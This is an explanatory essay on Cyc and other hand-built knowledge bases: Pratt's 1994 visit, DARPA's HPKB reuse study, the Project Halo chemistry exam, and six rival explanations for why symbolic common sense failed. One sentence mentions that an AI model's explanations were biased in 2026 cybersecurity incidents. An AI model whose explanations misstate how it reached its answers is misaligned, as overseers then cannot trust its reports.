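In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, meaning that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company Lucid was developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge and working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies.

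If the plan had worked, new assertions would have become much cheaper once Cyc could read. Liu estimates that they cost about $5 each from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. But many of the later assertions probably covered clients' businesses, and rules that a company has already written down are easier to formalize than common sense. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked each axiom by hand before entering it.

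### Vaughan Pratt's visit

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few outsiders who got to question Cyc, in a short session in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that neither its reasoning ability nor its knowledge was as good as advertised. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a 2001 online post about Pratt's report, says the session hardly got to the questions he had prepared. It estimates that Cyc's coverage was less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect.

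The post also shows why the number of assertions is a poor measure of progress. Cyc had 1.4 million assertions in 2001, three times as many as when Pratt saw it. But shortly before his visit, the staff had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies.

The brief 1994 session is still some evidence about Cyc, though it can't establish what a far larger system could do in 2023. Outsiders have little other evidence besides a chemistry exam that Cycorp entered and a study of how much other engineers reused the upper ontology. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do.

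### A failure, or half of a solution?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. After 40 years it had shown no evidence of general intelligence, and its known commercial uses were much like the expert systems and database tools that other companies sold.

Liu's best argument concerns reading. Lenat had long maintained that understanding English takes a large stock of common sense, and that a neural network trained from scratch couldn't acquire it. In an example from Lenat (1995), police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. Cyc had such knowledge but still couldn't read ordinary text well enough to learn from it. In his last paper Lenat proposed that language models translate English into CycL, but if that translation takes common sense, the models must have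 some.

That last paper, written with Marcus, is also the best defense of Cyc. Lenat and Marcus tried the translation with GPT-3, which produced a formula in which a date touched a blue object. They concede that chatbots were faster than Cyc, conversed better and could talk about almost anything. But they list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs and argue that language models struggled with most of them. Cyc could show every step of an argument and the source of every premise. It could also chain a hundred steps, withdraw a conclusion when new facts came in, weigh arguments for and against, and keep contexts apart.

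In one worked example, Cyc has to determine whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program assumes the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, learning of a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the chain of rules is the explanation.

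The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. If a chain of reasoning used six rules that each held 95% of the time, independently, all six would hold about 74% of the time. With a hundred such rules at 99% each, all would hold about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can lead to errors. Cyc once had certainty factors, as MYCIN did, but its builders removed them before 1989 and compared arguments instead.

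The most promising evidence for Cyc comes from a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, though it rests on Cycorp's own accounts. Researchers had found many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise, and Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each one. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. It predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in patient records. Lenat also said that 95% of the assertions used to answer the clinic's queries had been in Cyc before that work began. If so, Cyc's general knowledge carried over to a new field.

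Language models have improved on some items in Lenat and Marcus's list more than others. Their examples of brittleness included ChatGPT stating that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Current models rarely get such questions wrong. The biggest change is in deduction, where language models now write long mathematical proofs that proof-checking programs accept. Lenat and Marcus recommended pairing a fluent language model with strict logic, and this is a version of that pairing, but it doesn't need Cyc's common sense. It works because mathematical terms have exact definitions and theorems have no exceptions. A proof checker is less useful in the example of the smiling parent, because the rule that happy people smile has many exceptions.

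Other items on the list still favor Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) repeats the criticism that language models are unstable and brittle, and even the best models of late 2026 still answer easy questions inconsistently. Models can explain their answers, but these explanations are not records of the computation that produced the answers, and they can be biased, as Claude Mythos 5's were in the cybersecurity incidents of 2026.

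When Cyc gives a wrong answer, an engineer can trace it to a particular assertion and correct it, and the correction carries over to every later argument that uses the assertion. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a trained network. But few people outside Cycorp could use this advantage, because the full system was proprietary and the company stopped distributing OpenCyc, a free subset, in 2017.

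## Testing hand-built ontologies: the HPKB study and Project Halo

Few outsiders examined Cyc closely, but two projects around 2000 tested how useful parts of it were. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-year, $34 million program called High Performance Knowledge Bases (HPKB), in which engineers built new knowledge bases on top of general terms from Cyc. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan then paid for the Halo Pilot, in which Cycorp and two other teams encoded part of a chemistry textbook and had their programs answer an exam.

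### Building on Cyc's general terms

DARPA hoped that engineers could build large knowledge bases faster if they didn't start from scratch. One of its test problems was a fictional Persian Gulf crisis in which fighting between Iran and Saudi Arabia ends with the closing of the Strait of Hormuz. The knowledge base had to answer an analyst's questions, such as what risks Iran would face if it sponsored a terrorist attack. The organizers generated these questions from templates with billions of possible combinations, so nobody could prepare an answer to each one.

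Engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, started from an upper ontology of about 3,000 very general terms derived from Cyc. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) describes the five steps involved in reusing this ontology: translation, comprehension, slicing, reformulation and merging.

Translation was routine. For example, Cyc's #$genls became subclass-of in the format SRI's software could read. To understand the hierarchy, the engineers used a glossary and a program that drew it as a graph.

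Slicing means extracting the part of an ontology that a project needs. The engineers listed the terms they expected to use, and an algorithm added whatever those terms depended on. If the list includes the relation performed-by, for example, the algorithm adds the classes of things that the relation can connect and every more general class above those. The full upper ontology had 16,434 axioms. SRI's first slice kept 446 of them, and its final slice kept 2,544. Slicing kept the knowledge base manageable and let the engineers drop modeling decisions they disagreed with.

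Reformulation changes how an ontology expresses something. The upper ontology treated motherhood as a relation, as in (mother sue john), which on its own allows John to have two mothers or none. SRI turned it into a function, sue = mother(john), which guarantees exactly one. A theorem prover can then substitute one side of the equation for the other, which can shorten a proof but can also give the prover more possibilities to search.

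Merging combines knowledge bases written by different people. SRI and a group at Stanford had both described one party supporting another's action, such as a terrorist attack. An ontology can represent this with a special class of events, supporting-terrorist-attack, or by giving every action a property called supports, with the attack as its value. Either representation can express the facts, but a rule written for one doesn't apply to facts stated in the other. The two groups met and settled on the supports property.

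The engineers also had to put the questions into the ontology's terms. One question was "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?" In ordinary logical notation, SRI's version amounts to:

∃x (Attack(x) ∧ By(x, Iran) ∧ Weapon(x, BallisticMissile) ∧ StartsAfter(x, ShahsReign))

This formula matches an attack that Iran carried out with a ballistic missile after the Shah's reign ended. The upper ontology supplied the relations, and the engineers added ballistic missiles as a new kind of weapon. But the formula replaces "launched" with "attack", so a test launch wouldn't count, and it has no condition about wartime. Perhaps the engineers assumed that a missile attack implies a war, in which case they made that judgment before the program began reasoning.

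### How much SRI reused

In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) studied reuse in the first year of HPKB and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. They measured the rate of reuse as k/n, where n is the number of terms a new knowledge base needs and k is the number of those terms an older one already contains.

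SRI's final report, Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, applies this measure to the knowledge base that existed at the end of the project:

| Earlier source | Share of all terms in the final knowledge base | Share of terms used in answering the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper ontology derived from Cyc | 16% | 17% |
| SRI's knowledge base after the first year | 21% | 21% |
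| SRI's knowledge base just before the final evaluation | 62% | 67% |

The gap between 16% and 62% is weaker evidence for domain-specific knowledge than it looks, because the 62% comes from an almost finished version of the same knowledge base. That figure implies that the engineers added more than a third of the terms after the final evaluation had begun. The year-old version is a fairer comparison. It covered much the same subject, and many of the first year's questions came up again, yet it supplied only slightly more terms than the upper ontology.

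These rates also depend on how much the new knowledge base grew. The final version had nearly four times as many axioms as the one from the year before, so a low percentage doesn't mean the old terms were bad. SRI found every term it needed for time and for paths such as pipelines. For space, it found the term "borders-with" but had to define "eastern" and "western" itself.

But the upper ontology contained no if-then rules. SRI took names and a hierarchy from Cyc, while the rules about risks, threats and interests were new. HPKB therefore tested whether Cyc's general vocabulary was reusable, and it provides little evidence about Lenat's larger claim that Cyc's common-sense rules would make other programs less brittle.

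### General enough to share, specific enough to use

*Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (1991) expressed the hope that engineers would assemble new systems largely from existing parts. One obstacle is the trade-off between usability, how well an ontology suits one particular purpose, and reusability, how well it suits several. *Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability* (1999) reports that it was hard to achieve both in an ontology shared by several programs for planning air campaigns.

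The Gulf crisis shows why. Almost any military project can use the term "weapon", but little follows from knowing that something is a weapon. Much more follows from knowing that it is a ballistic missile, if somebody has entered facts about range and launch sites, but a project about hostage-taking has no use for those facts. Each added detail also brings an assumption that the next project may have to remove.

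Reuse also takes effort, because engineers have to learn an ontology before they can adapt it. In *Issues with Meta-Knowledge*, a 1999 panel discussion with colleagues, Tim Menzies and Klaus-Dieter Althoff compared this with reusing ordinary software. According to one cost model, learning enough to change a small part of an existing module takes about as much effort as rewriting 60% of it. Menzies and Althoff conceded that the figure might not apply to ontologies.

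Enrico Motta, on the other side, cited a company that used an ontology to formalize the regulations for truck cabins and cut the time to design a cabin's layout from four months to one day. Menzies replied that the company had also used a constraint analyzer, and that it wasn't clear which of the two had saved the time. SRI's reuse rates don't show time savings either, since they measure only how many terms engineers reused. Chaudhri and colleagues add that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, which is another obstacle to reuse.

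### Three programs take a chemistry exam

Vulcan's long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer new questions about much of science and explain its answers. For the Halo Pilot, which began in 2002, Vulcan hired Cycorp, Ontoprise, and an SRI-led team that included the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing. Each team had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college-level chemistry textbook, covering quantities in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan chose these pages partly because they didn't require a program to interpret diagrams or reason about uncertainty.

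The exam was modeled on the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American high school students take for college credit. It had 100 questions that the teams had not seen, divided into 168 graded parts. Three chemistry professors independently gave each part up to one point for correctness and up to one for the explanation. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, give SRI's scores in detail and the totals for the other teams:

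| Part of the exam | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (50 points) | 70% | about 70% | just over 50% |
| Detailed answers (80 points) | 42% | below Cycorp | slightly ahead of the others |
| Free-form answers (38 points) | 35% | well below SRI | well below SRI |
| Correctness overall | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Explanations overall | 36% | 32% | 24% |

All three graders ranked SRI's program first, according to the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*. The program's score of 49% corresponded to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, slightly above the human average of 2.82 and enough for credit at some good universities. The comparison is rough because human candidates have to study the whole syllabus and at the time lost points for wrong guesses, while the programs had to cover only 70 pages and faced no such penalty.

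Still, Vulcan had deliberately set a demanding test and expected lower scores. The multiple-choice questions had five options each, so guessing would have earned about 20% on them.

The cost was much less encouraging. Each team spent roughly $10,000 per page, and at that rate a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. By Barker and colleagues' figures, SRI's team put in about 28 person-months, or more than one person-week per page.

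### Two weeks of translation

Once Vulcan had locked away the finished systems, each team spent two weeks translating the English exam questions into its own formal language, so none of the programs processed the original English.

One multiple-choice question asks what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. SRI's translation introduces a reaction, R, and lists the two substances as its raw materials. It then attaches a test to each possible answer. In simplified form, the first two are:

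Choose (a) if no product of R is a precipitate.

Choose (b) if one product of R is sodium nitrate and it is a precipitate.

The program then identified both substances as ionic compounds, so it classified the reaction as one in which two compounds exchange ions. It derived the products, nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate, and found in a table from the textbook that nickel hydroxide doesn't dissolve in water. It therefore classified it as a precipitate and chose the right answer, (d).

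But a person had already decided that the mixing was a reaction and that the two substances were its raw materials, and had chosen the test to apply for each of the five answers. A student has to do all this during the exam. A clinician did the same sort of work when typing "yes" in response to MYCIN's question about a "compromised host".

A committee checked every translation. Its rule was that someone fluent in both English and the formal language should not be able to infer anything from the translation that the English didn't support. This kept the engineers from adding facts, but they still had to classify, because even a faithful translation has to put "mixed together" into some category. Only Ontoprise tested whether a different translation would change the results. It retranslated two questions and got similar answers, but that sample is too small to settle much.

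### Why Cyc's extra knowledge didn't help

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others. It included 14,000 existing Cyc concepts and about 1,000 new ones. The evaluators found no measurable benefit from the additional knowledge anywhere in the exam. They had expected it to help in the free-form section, which went a little beyond the textbook and sometimes called for common sense, but SRI did much better than Cycorp there.

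Cycorp lost some points for reasons that had little to do with its ontology. When its program couldn't prove any of the five options in a multiple-choice question, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, and sometimes it was left with several letters, which earned no credit. The other two teams had hard-coded whether to look for a direct proof or eliminate options. Cyc also generated its own English explanations, while the other teams relied on templates that people had written for particular rules. Some of Cyc's explanations were more than 16 pages long. Graders rarely found mistakes in them but complained that trivial steps buried the chemistry.

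Even so, these results show little sign that a general ontology was useful. Ontoprise came second with an ontology it had written from scratch. SRI did start from a library of general concepts, but Barker and colleagues estimate that only 10–20% of the final knowledge base came from it, about the same share as in HPKB. A likelier reason for SRI's lead is that it employed four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws for the engineers to encode. The other teams later said they would involve subject experts if they did the project again.

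### Where the programs lost points

Before the exam, the teams drew up a taxonomy of the ways such systems fail, and afterward they tried to assign every lost point to one of its categories. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) report in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* that the taxonomy needed finer and more precise categories. All the systems had three broad problems: faulty models of the chemistry, poor explanations, and difficulty keeping an expressive language fast. Cycorp's program ran for over 12 hours, compared with 5 for SRI's and 2 for Ontoprise's.

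A chemist would have caught many of SRI's modeling errors. For example, the engineers had entered the false rule that only cations (positively charged ions) can be Lewis acids. They had also assumed that any question asking for an ionic equation was about chemicals in solution, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300°C. This is the qualification problem again, because the engineers didn't see that their rule depended on a condition until a question violated it.

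Encoding the textbook faithfully wasn't enough either. Ontoprise first encoded the text without looking at Vulcan's sample questions, and could handle only about 30% of them. It reached about 70% after consulting the questions and revising the knowledge base.

All three programs did very badly on a question about phenol, a weak acid. It asks for the pH of a very dilute solution, 10⁻⁵ moles per liter, and then whether the value is acceptable. The usual method starts from the acid's equilibrium constant:

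Ka = [H⁺][A⁻] / [HA] = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

The square brackets stand for concentrations. Each phenol molecule (HA) that splits produces one hydrogen ion (H⁺) and one negative ion (A⁻), so those two concentrations are equal. Very little of the phenol splits, so [HA] stays at about 10⁻⁵. This gives:

[H⁺] ≈ √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

pH = −log₁₀[H⁺] ≈ 7.4

Pure water has a pH of 7 and acids lower it, but this calculation implies that adding an acid made the water slightly alkaline. The method leaves out the hydrogen ions that water itself produces, about 10⁻⁷ moles per liter. This is normally harmless, but here the water produces more of them than the phenol does. Including them gives a pH of about 6.97.

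An engineer could easily add a rule that flags any acid with a pH above 7. But the question also requires explaining the unreasonable value, which a program can't do without some representation of its own method and of what the method leaves out. The programs could apply the formula but had no such representation.

Another question asked for the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a coefficient 3 in front of it. The subscript means each molecule contains three oxygen atoms, while the coefficient means there are three molecules. SRI's knowledge base had adequate vocabulary for the question, with a separate concept for each, but nobody had encoded how they differ, and the program had no general method for comparing concepts. Barker and colleagues note that the engineers could have got around some such questions by writing a more elaborate query, but this might have broken the rule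 about faithful translation.

### Letting scientists enter the knowledge

Vulcan began the project's second phase in 2004. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) lists the pilot's limitations: it covered a small part of one science, and it relied on specialists in logic to encode the knowledge and translate every question by hand. The new system, AURA, covered parts of the physics, chemistry and biology syllabuses, and its designers tried to make both tasks possible without specialists.

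Scientists with about 20 hours of training enter knowledge into AURA mostly by drawing graphs. A graph of a cell might have a node for the nucleus and another for the chromosome, with a labeled link showing that the chromosome is inside the nucleus. AURA turns the graph into logical rules and fills in some things the scientist leaves out. If a scientist marks two descriptions of a water molecule as describing the same molecule, AURA also treats their hydrogen ions as the same, even when this doesn't strictly follow. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses can be wrong, but report that in practice they rarely are.

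Knowledge engineers had already written the top of the ontology, a library of general classes such as Attach and Physical Object, and the scientists defined their own concepts in terms of these. The designers decided against having AURA read the textbooks automatically because they didn't expect any automatic method to represent the content accurately enough. They expected the kinds of knowledge AURA could accept to be enough for about half of the AP questions.

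A different person, with at least a high school education and four hours of training, asks the questions. Ordinary exam English was too hard for the program. About 40% of the questions contained expressions that refer directly back to something mentioned earlier, as "it" often does, and the team counted 29 linguistic phenomena of this sort. So the user rewrites each question in simplified English, with feedback from the program, and AURA translates the result into logic. The software and the user now share the work that had taken the pilot's engineers two weeks.

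## Rival explanations of the failure

Hand-built systems configured computers and passed part of a chemistry exam, but none acquired general common sense. Six explanations for this have had serious defenders. Several can be true at once. Cyc, for example, may have both lacked perception and suffered from secrecy. But the explanations imply different things about systems that learn their categories from data, so the results of those systems provide some test of them.

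### Too little knowledge

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) held that a program's competence comes mainly from specific knowledge and that sophisticated reasoning methods add little. Their best evidence was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms cut this to about 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge to about 1.07 million. When the builders added rules for interpreting one more kind of laboratory measurement, only one structure remained.

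On this view, a program is brittle because it lacks the relevant facts. If somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, people realize that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones may fall through. A typical program for scheduling factory machines can't adapt, because its builders left out everything about base plates that scheduling didn't normally require. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program with a broad enough knowledge base could work out the consequences.

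They estimated that people know about a million things, counted in frames, the records Cyc used at the time. One calculation multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, giving 900,000. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed that a person forms four long-term memories an hour over the 200,000 hours before turning 21, giving 800,000.

They also argued that a program with little knowledge can't learn much, so people would have to write the first large store of knowledge by hand. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among unrealistic wishes. Evolution has prepared babies' brains for learning, so babies aren't a counterexample.

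Cyc's later history is the main evidence against Lenat and Feigenbaum, since it still couldn't learn by reading after Lenat judged that most of its general knowledge was in place. Language models also start from random weights and learn from text, which the two had thought impractical without a hand-written store of knowledge. They were right, however, that a capable system needs an enormous amount of knowledge.

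### Deduction as a model of thinking

Drew McDermott (not John McDermott, who built XCON) helped devise the Yale shooting problem and had been a leading logicist. Logicists wanted to write down what people know in formal logic, before deciding how a program would use it, and then have the program deduce what to do. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott concluded that too little of ordinary thinking is deduction for this to work.

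In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) discuss McDermott's example of deciding whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. This takes knowledge about holes, bending wire and the shapes of keys, but storing it all in one language doesn't tell a program which facts to combine. Some logicists proposed adding a metatheory, a further set of statements about how to use the facts. McDermott answered that nothing general can be said about metatheories, and that anyone who writes a powerful enough one is just programming.

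*Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1987) explains the difficulty by treating each inference as an action. Any set of axioms has endless consequences, most of them useless, and which ones are worth deriving depends on what the reasoner wants. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore be "competent or comatose". Doyle still thought researchers should formalize knowledge before programming, provided they also formalized preferences and plans.

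McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, called McDermott's paper a "recantation" and said he was not discouraged. But his own *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) contain an example that helps McDermott. You can measure a building by dropping a barometer off the roof and timing its fall. If it takes 3 seconds, then:

s = ½gt² = ½ × 9.8 × 3² ≈ 44 meters

The calculation is deductive once you have the formula, but you first have to see that the formula applies and know when to start and stop the watch. McCarthy agreed that matching a model to the world takes other kinds of reasoning too. His main objection was that the critics had nothing better. To beat the logicists, he wrote, they would need a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise". In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) replied that the lack of an alternative doesn't make a bad theory good.

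Trained networks are probably the alternative McCarthy asked for. If McDermott was right, a system that learns should reason mostly by plausible guesses and use strict deduction as a special skill. This fairly well describes a language model that drafts a proof and sends it to a proof checker. But McDermott's account doesn't cover every failure. MYCIN's bad advice on cholera, for example, came from missing concepts, not faulty inference. Birnbaum, otherwise a harsh critic of the logicists, credited them with drawing attention to this question of which concepts a system has.

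### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking symbolic AI in the 1960s. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, traces symbolic AI to philosophers such as Descartes, who took understanding to consist of representations built up from simple elements. Dreyfus thought this tradition had misdescribed everyday life, in which people mostly rely on skills for dealing with things and other people. Following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he described these skills as "dispositions to respond to the solicitations of situations" that need no stored descriptions.

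In the milling example, a machinist holding a small part will notice the hole, while one with a large part may never think about it. No list of the machine's features could include everything relevant to every possible job. An engineer can fix the relevant features for chess because the rules determine them, but Physics World's *Why artifical intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* summarizes Dreyfus's view as holding that there is no "frame of all frames". More facts would not have helped Cyc, because each fact needs a context that determines when it matters. Dennett and Fodor had raised much the same problem about relevance. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) reports Dreyfus's diagnosis that the problem arises partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behavior.

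In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert objected that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as proof that none exists. He added that a beginner could write some of the programs Dreyfus had classified as impossible. Language models now support his criticism, since they run on digital computers and can discuss a hole in a base plate without anyone having listed the jobs it affects.

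However, they do this without hand-written rules, and Dreyfus was closer to right about that. He said that simulated neural networks share crucial features of human skill. But he and his brother concluded in their essay that networks, like symbolic programs, still had "a very long way to go", because human intelligence depends on an organism's purposes and its culture. This might matter partly because any two objects are alike in countless ways. A network could sort mugs by shape, glaze or the background of the photograph, while people who want to drink from them care about other things. So if Dreyfus was right, networks should acquire skills without rules but sometimes generalize in ways people would not.

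### Symbols without perception or action

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought researchers had skipped the difficult part, which was turning what a program sees into facts it can reason about. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he considered a program that is told that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on one. With these facts it can work out how a hungry person might reach some bananas. But a photograph of the room shows only colors, shadows and objects that partly hide one another, and the researchers had already reduced these to two short statements.

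Brooks built robots out of layers that each connected sensors to movement. In one robot, the bottom layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. No central reasoner held a description of the room, and the robot used its sensors again whenever it needed information.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each definition leads only to more unknown symbols. MYCIN's rules likewise connected symbols only to other symbols, and the clinician had to connect the word "headache" to an actual headache.

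Harnad proposed giving a system learned detectors for some basic categories and building the rest from these. If it can recognize horses and stripes, you can tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it should recognize the first zebra it sees. He thought neural networks might learn the detectors.

Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that Cyc only needed to describe perception and movement in enough detail to understand people who perceive and move. Nobody has shown how to extend Brooks's approach from avoiding obstacles to reasoning about chemistry. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, was sympathetic to Brooks's approach but objected that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings.

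Language models trained only on text come close to Harnad's dictionary learner. They can explain how to open a key ring or why a mug shouldn't go in the microwave, which they shouldn't be able to do if grounding were strictly necessary. This doesn't settle whether they understand what the words mean. Birnbaum suggests an answer that allows for degrees, in which a representation gets its meaning from its role in a system's processes and ultimately in perception and action. For example, he says "prime number" doesn't mean the same to him as to a number theorist.

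A weaker version of the explanation predicts that learned systems will be least reliable where they have to connect words to things. The perception errors that Kelly and colleagues found are only modest support for this, because many of their questions are about pictures, which makes such errors more likely.

### More computation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, blamed the decision to enter human knowledge at all. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) covers chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built what they knew into their systems, which helped for a while. Then simpler methods based on search or learning overtook those systems as computing got cheaper.

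Hand-coding has no comparable way to speed up, and Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves expected its rate to stay roughly constant. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, while a team of 30 people still writes about as many rules per year as it did at the start.

More than 30 years before Sutton's essay, the same two authors argued against relying on faster machines. To match what the chemists' rules did for Dendral, a blind search would have to run about 43 million times faster. That is a little over 25 doublings, or about 50 years at one every two years. Chess is similar. With about 30 legal moves per turn, looking one turn further ahead takes about 30 times as much computation, so a decade of progress adds roughly one turn. Knowledge can help more than speed because it removes whole branches of the search.

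Sutton's answer, a good one, is that a machine can learn this knowledge too. AlphaZero played chess against itself to learn which positions were promising, without grandmasters having to write anything down, and then used what it had learned to narrow its search.

Brooks objected to Sutton's essay, arguing that people had designed the structure of image-recognition networks and labelled their training pictures. Language models also depend heavily on people, because they learn from human writing. Sutton's lesson is therefore more convincing about hand-written rules than about human knowledge in general. It also better explains why learned systems overtook Cyc than why Cyc failed to reach its own goals in the 1990s, when learned systems were not yet serious competition.

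Sutton's view implies that categories people build into a learning system will help it at first, then hold it back once it has more data and computation. It gives no reason to expect that the categories the system learns will be easy for people to understand.

### Overselling and secrecy

AI researchers often promised too much. Gryz quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Twenty years later, expert systems were a fashionable business, and the main international AI conference drew over 7,500 people. Many companies bought specialized computers to run them. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, as ordinary workstations became cheaper and fast enough to run the same programs. DARPA cut its AI spending around the same time. Companies found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and often stopped using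 the name.

A conversation among industry veterans, published by the Computer History Museum (2020), shows how thoroughly the term "expert systems" went out of use. Asked whether anyone still used it, Brad Allen said there were still expert systems conferences, but that this didn't mean he had gone to them.

Cyc survived the collapse but cut itself off from other researchers. Provo (2022), in *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams*, describes how the critic Hamid Ekbia had to rely on the report of Pratt's 1994 visit and on a customer training course that could take years to get into. Ramanathan Guha, one of Cyc's main developers, left in the mid-1990s and later said that the system's builders had expected it to "wake up" and hadn't focused on getting many people to contribute.

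All this probably slowed the work and certainly made it harder to judge, but it is less convincing as the root cause. Cyc had paid staff for four decades, and the Halo Pilot had generous funding and independent graders, yet encoding knowledge by hand remained slow and expensive in both. Neural network researchers also went through years with little money or prestige, and they recovered when their methods began to work.

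This explanation suggests that companies selling learned systems for jobs the systems can't do reliably will lose their customers' trust in the same way, and that outsiders will struggle to study the faults of systems kept secret. It doesn't imply anything about what categories a learned system will have.

### Hand-built ontologies that work

The attempt to write down general common sense failed, but people still build ontologies by hand for narrower purposes, and some are very successful. After leaving Cyc, Guha helped develop the basic format for labelled data on the web and then created Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engine companies coordinate. Web developers can use it to label what a page describes, such as a product. Like Cyc's upper ontology, Schema.org puts everything under the category Thing, but nobody expects a computer to understand a page by using it.

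The standard example in biology is the Gene Ontology. Researchers studying flies, mice and yeast began it in 1998 because they used different words for the same processes. Its terms describe what a gene's product does, which larger process it contributes to and where in the cell it acts. Curators assign these terms to genes and record the type of evidence for each assignment.

Suppose an experiment finds 200 genes that become more active after a cell is exposed to radiation. If 2% of the organism's genes (400 of 20,000) carry the label "DNA repair", a random list of 200 should include about four. If the actual list includes 20, the cell is probably repairing its DNA. The computer only has to follow the hierarchy of terms and count genes.

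SNOMED CT does a similar job for health records, with over 350,000 concepts. It defines bacterial pneumonia partly by its site, the lungs, and its cause, bacteria. A hospital can therefore search for all bacterial infections of the lungs and find patients with bacterial pneumonia, even if their records never use the search phrase.

These ontologies cover fields whose members share a technical vocabulary and agree on how to settle disputes about it. A trained person usually chooses the term for each case, or at least checks the choice. People use the ontologies mainly to find and count records, so a missing label usually makes a result incomplete, whereas a missing concept in MYCIN could lead to dangerous treatment. Permanent organizations also revise both ontologies, much as Digital revised XCON.

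Agreement is harder to find outside such fields. Provo gives the example of Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit in many languages. Its item for ice cream has the Italian label "gelato", but a separate item is called "gelato" in English and "gelato italiano" in Italian. The second item's Italian description specifies percentages of milk fat and air. Biologists have similar arguments about their terms, but they can often settle them with an experiment.

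Language models can now do some of the work of describing cases in an ontology's terms. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Mengzhou Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sets of genes grouped under a Gene Ontology term and asked what the genes had in common. Its answer was similar to the official term in 73% of cases. For sets of genes chosen at random, it correctly reported no confidence in 87% of cases, while the other four models tested often gave confident answers. GPT-4's training data probably included text about many of these genes, so the 73% partly reflects memory.

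GeneAgent, which Zhizheng Wang and colleagues described the same year, has a language model check its own claims about a set of genes against curated databases. Two experts reviewed 132 claims and judged 92% of the checks correct. The arrangement still makes sense even though the models in these studies are old, because a language model can interpret text flexibly, which Cyc never could, and its claims can be checked against the hand-built databases.

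### Predictions for learned systems

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too little knowledge | Systems that start without hand-written knowledge will stall | Wrong for language models, though they need vast amounts of text |
| Deduction is the wrong model | Learned systems will mostly guess, with deduction as a special skill | Fits models that draft proofs for a checker |
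| No context-free categories | Networks will gain skills without rules but generalize differently from people | The skills have come; how far the categories differ is unsettled |
| No tie to perception or action | Text-only systems will fail, or at least be weak at connecting words to things | The strict version looks wrong; perception is still a weak point |
| Hand work can't keep pace | Learned categories will displace built-in ones as computation grows | Largely right, but the training data is still human work |
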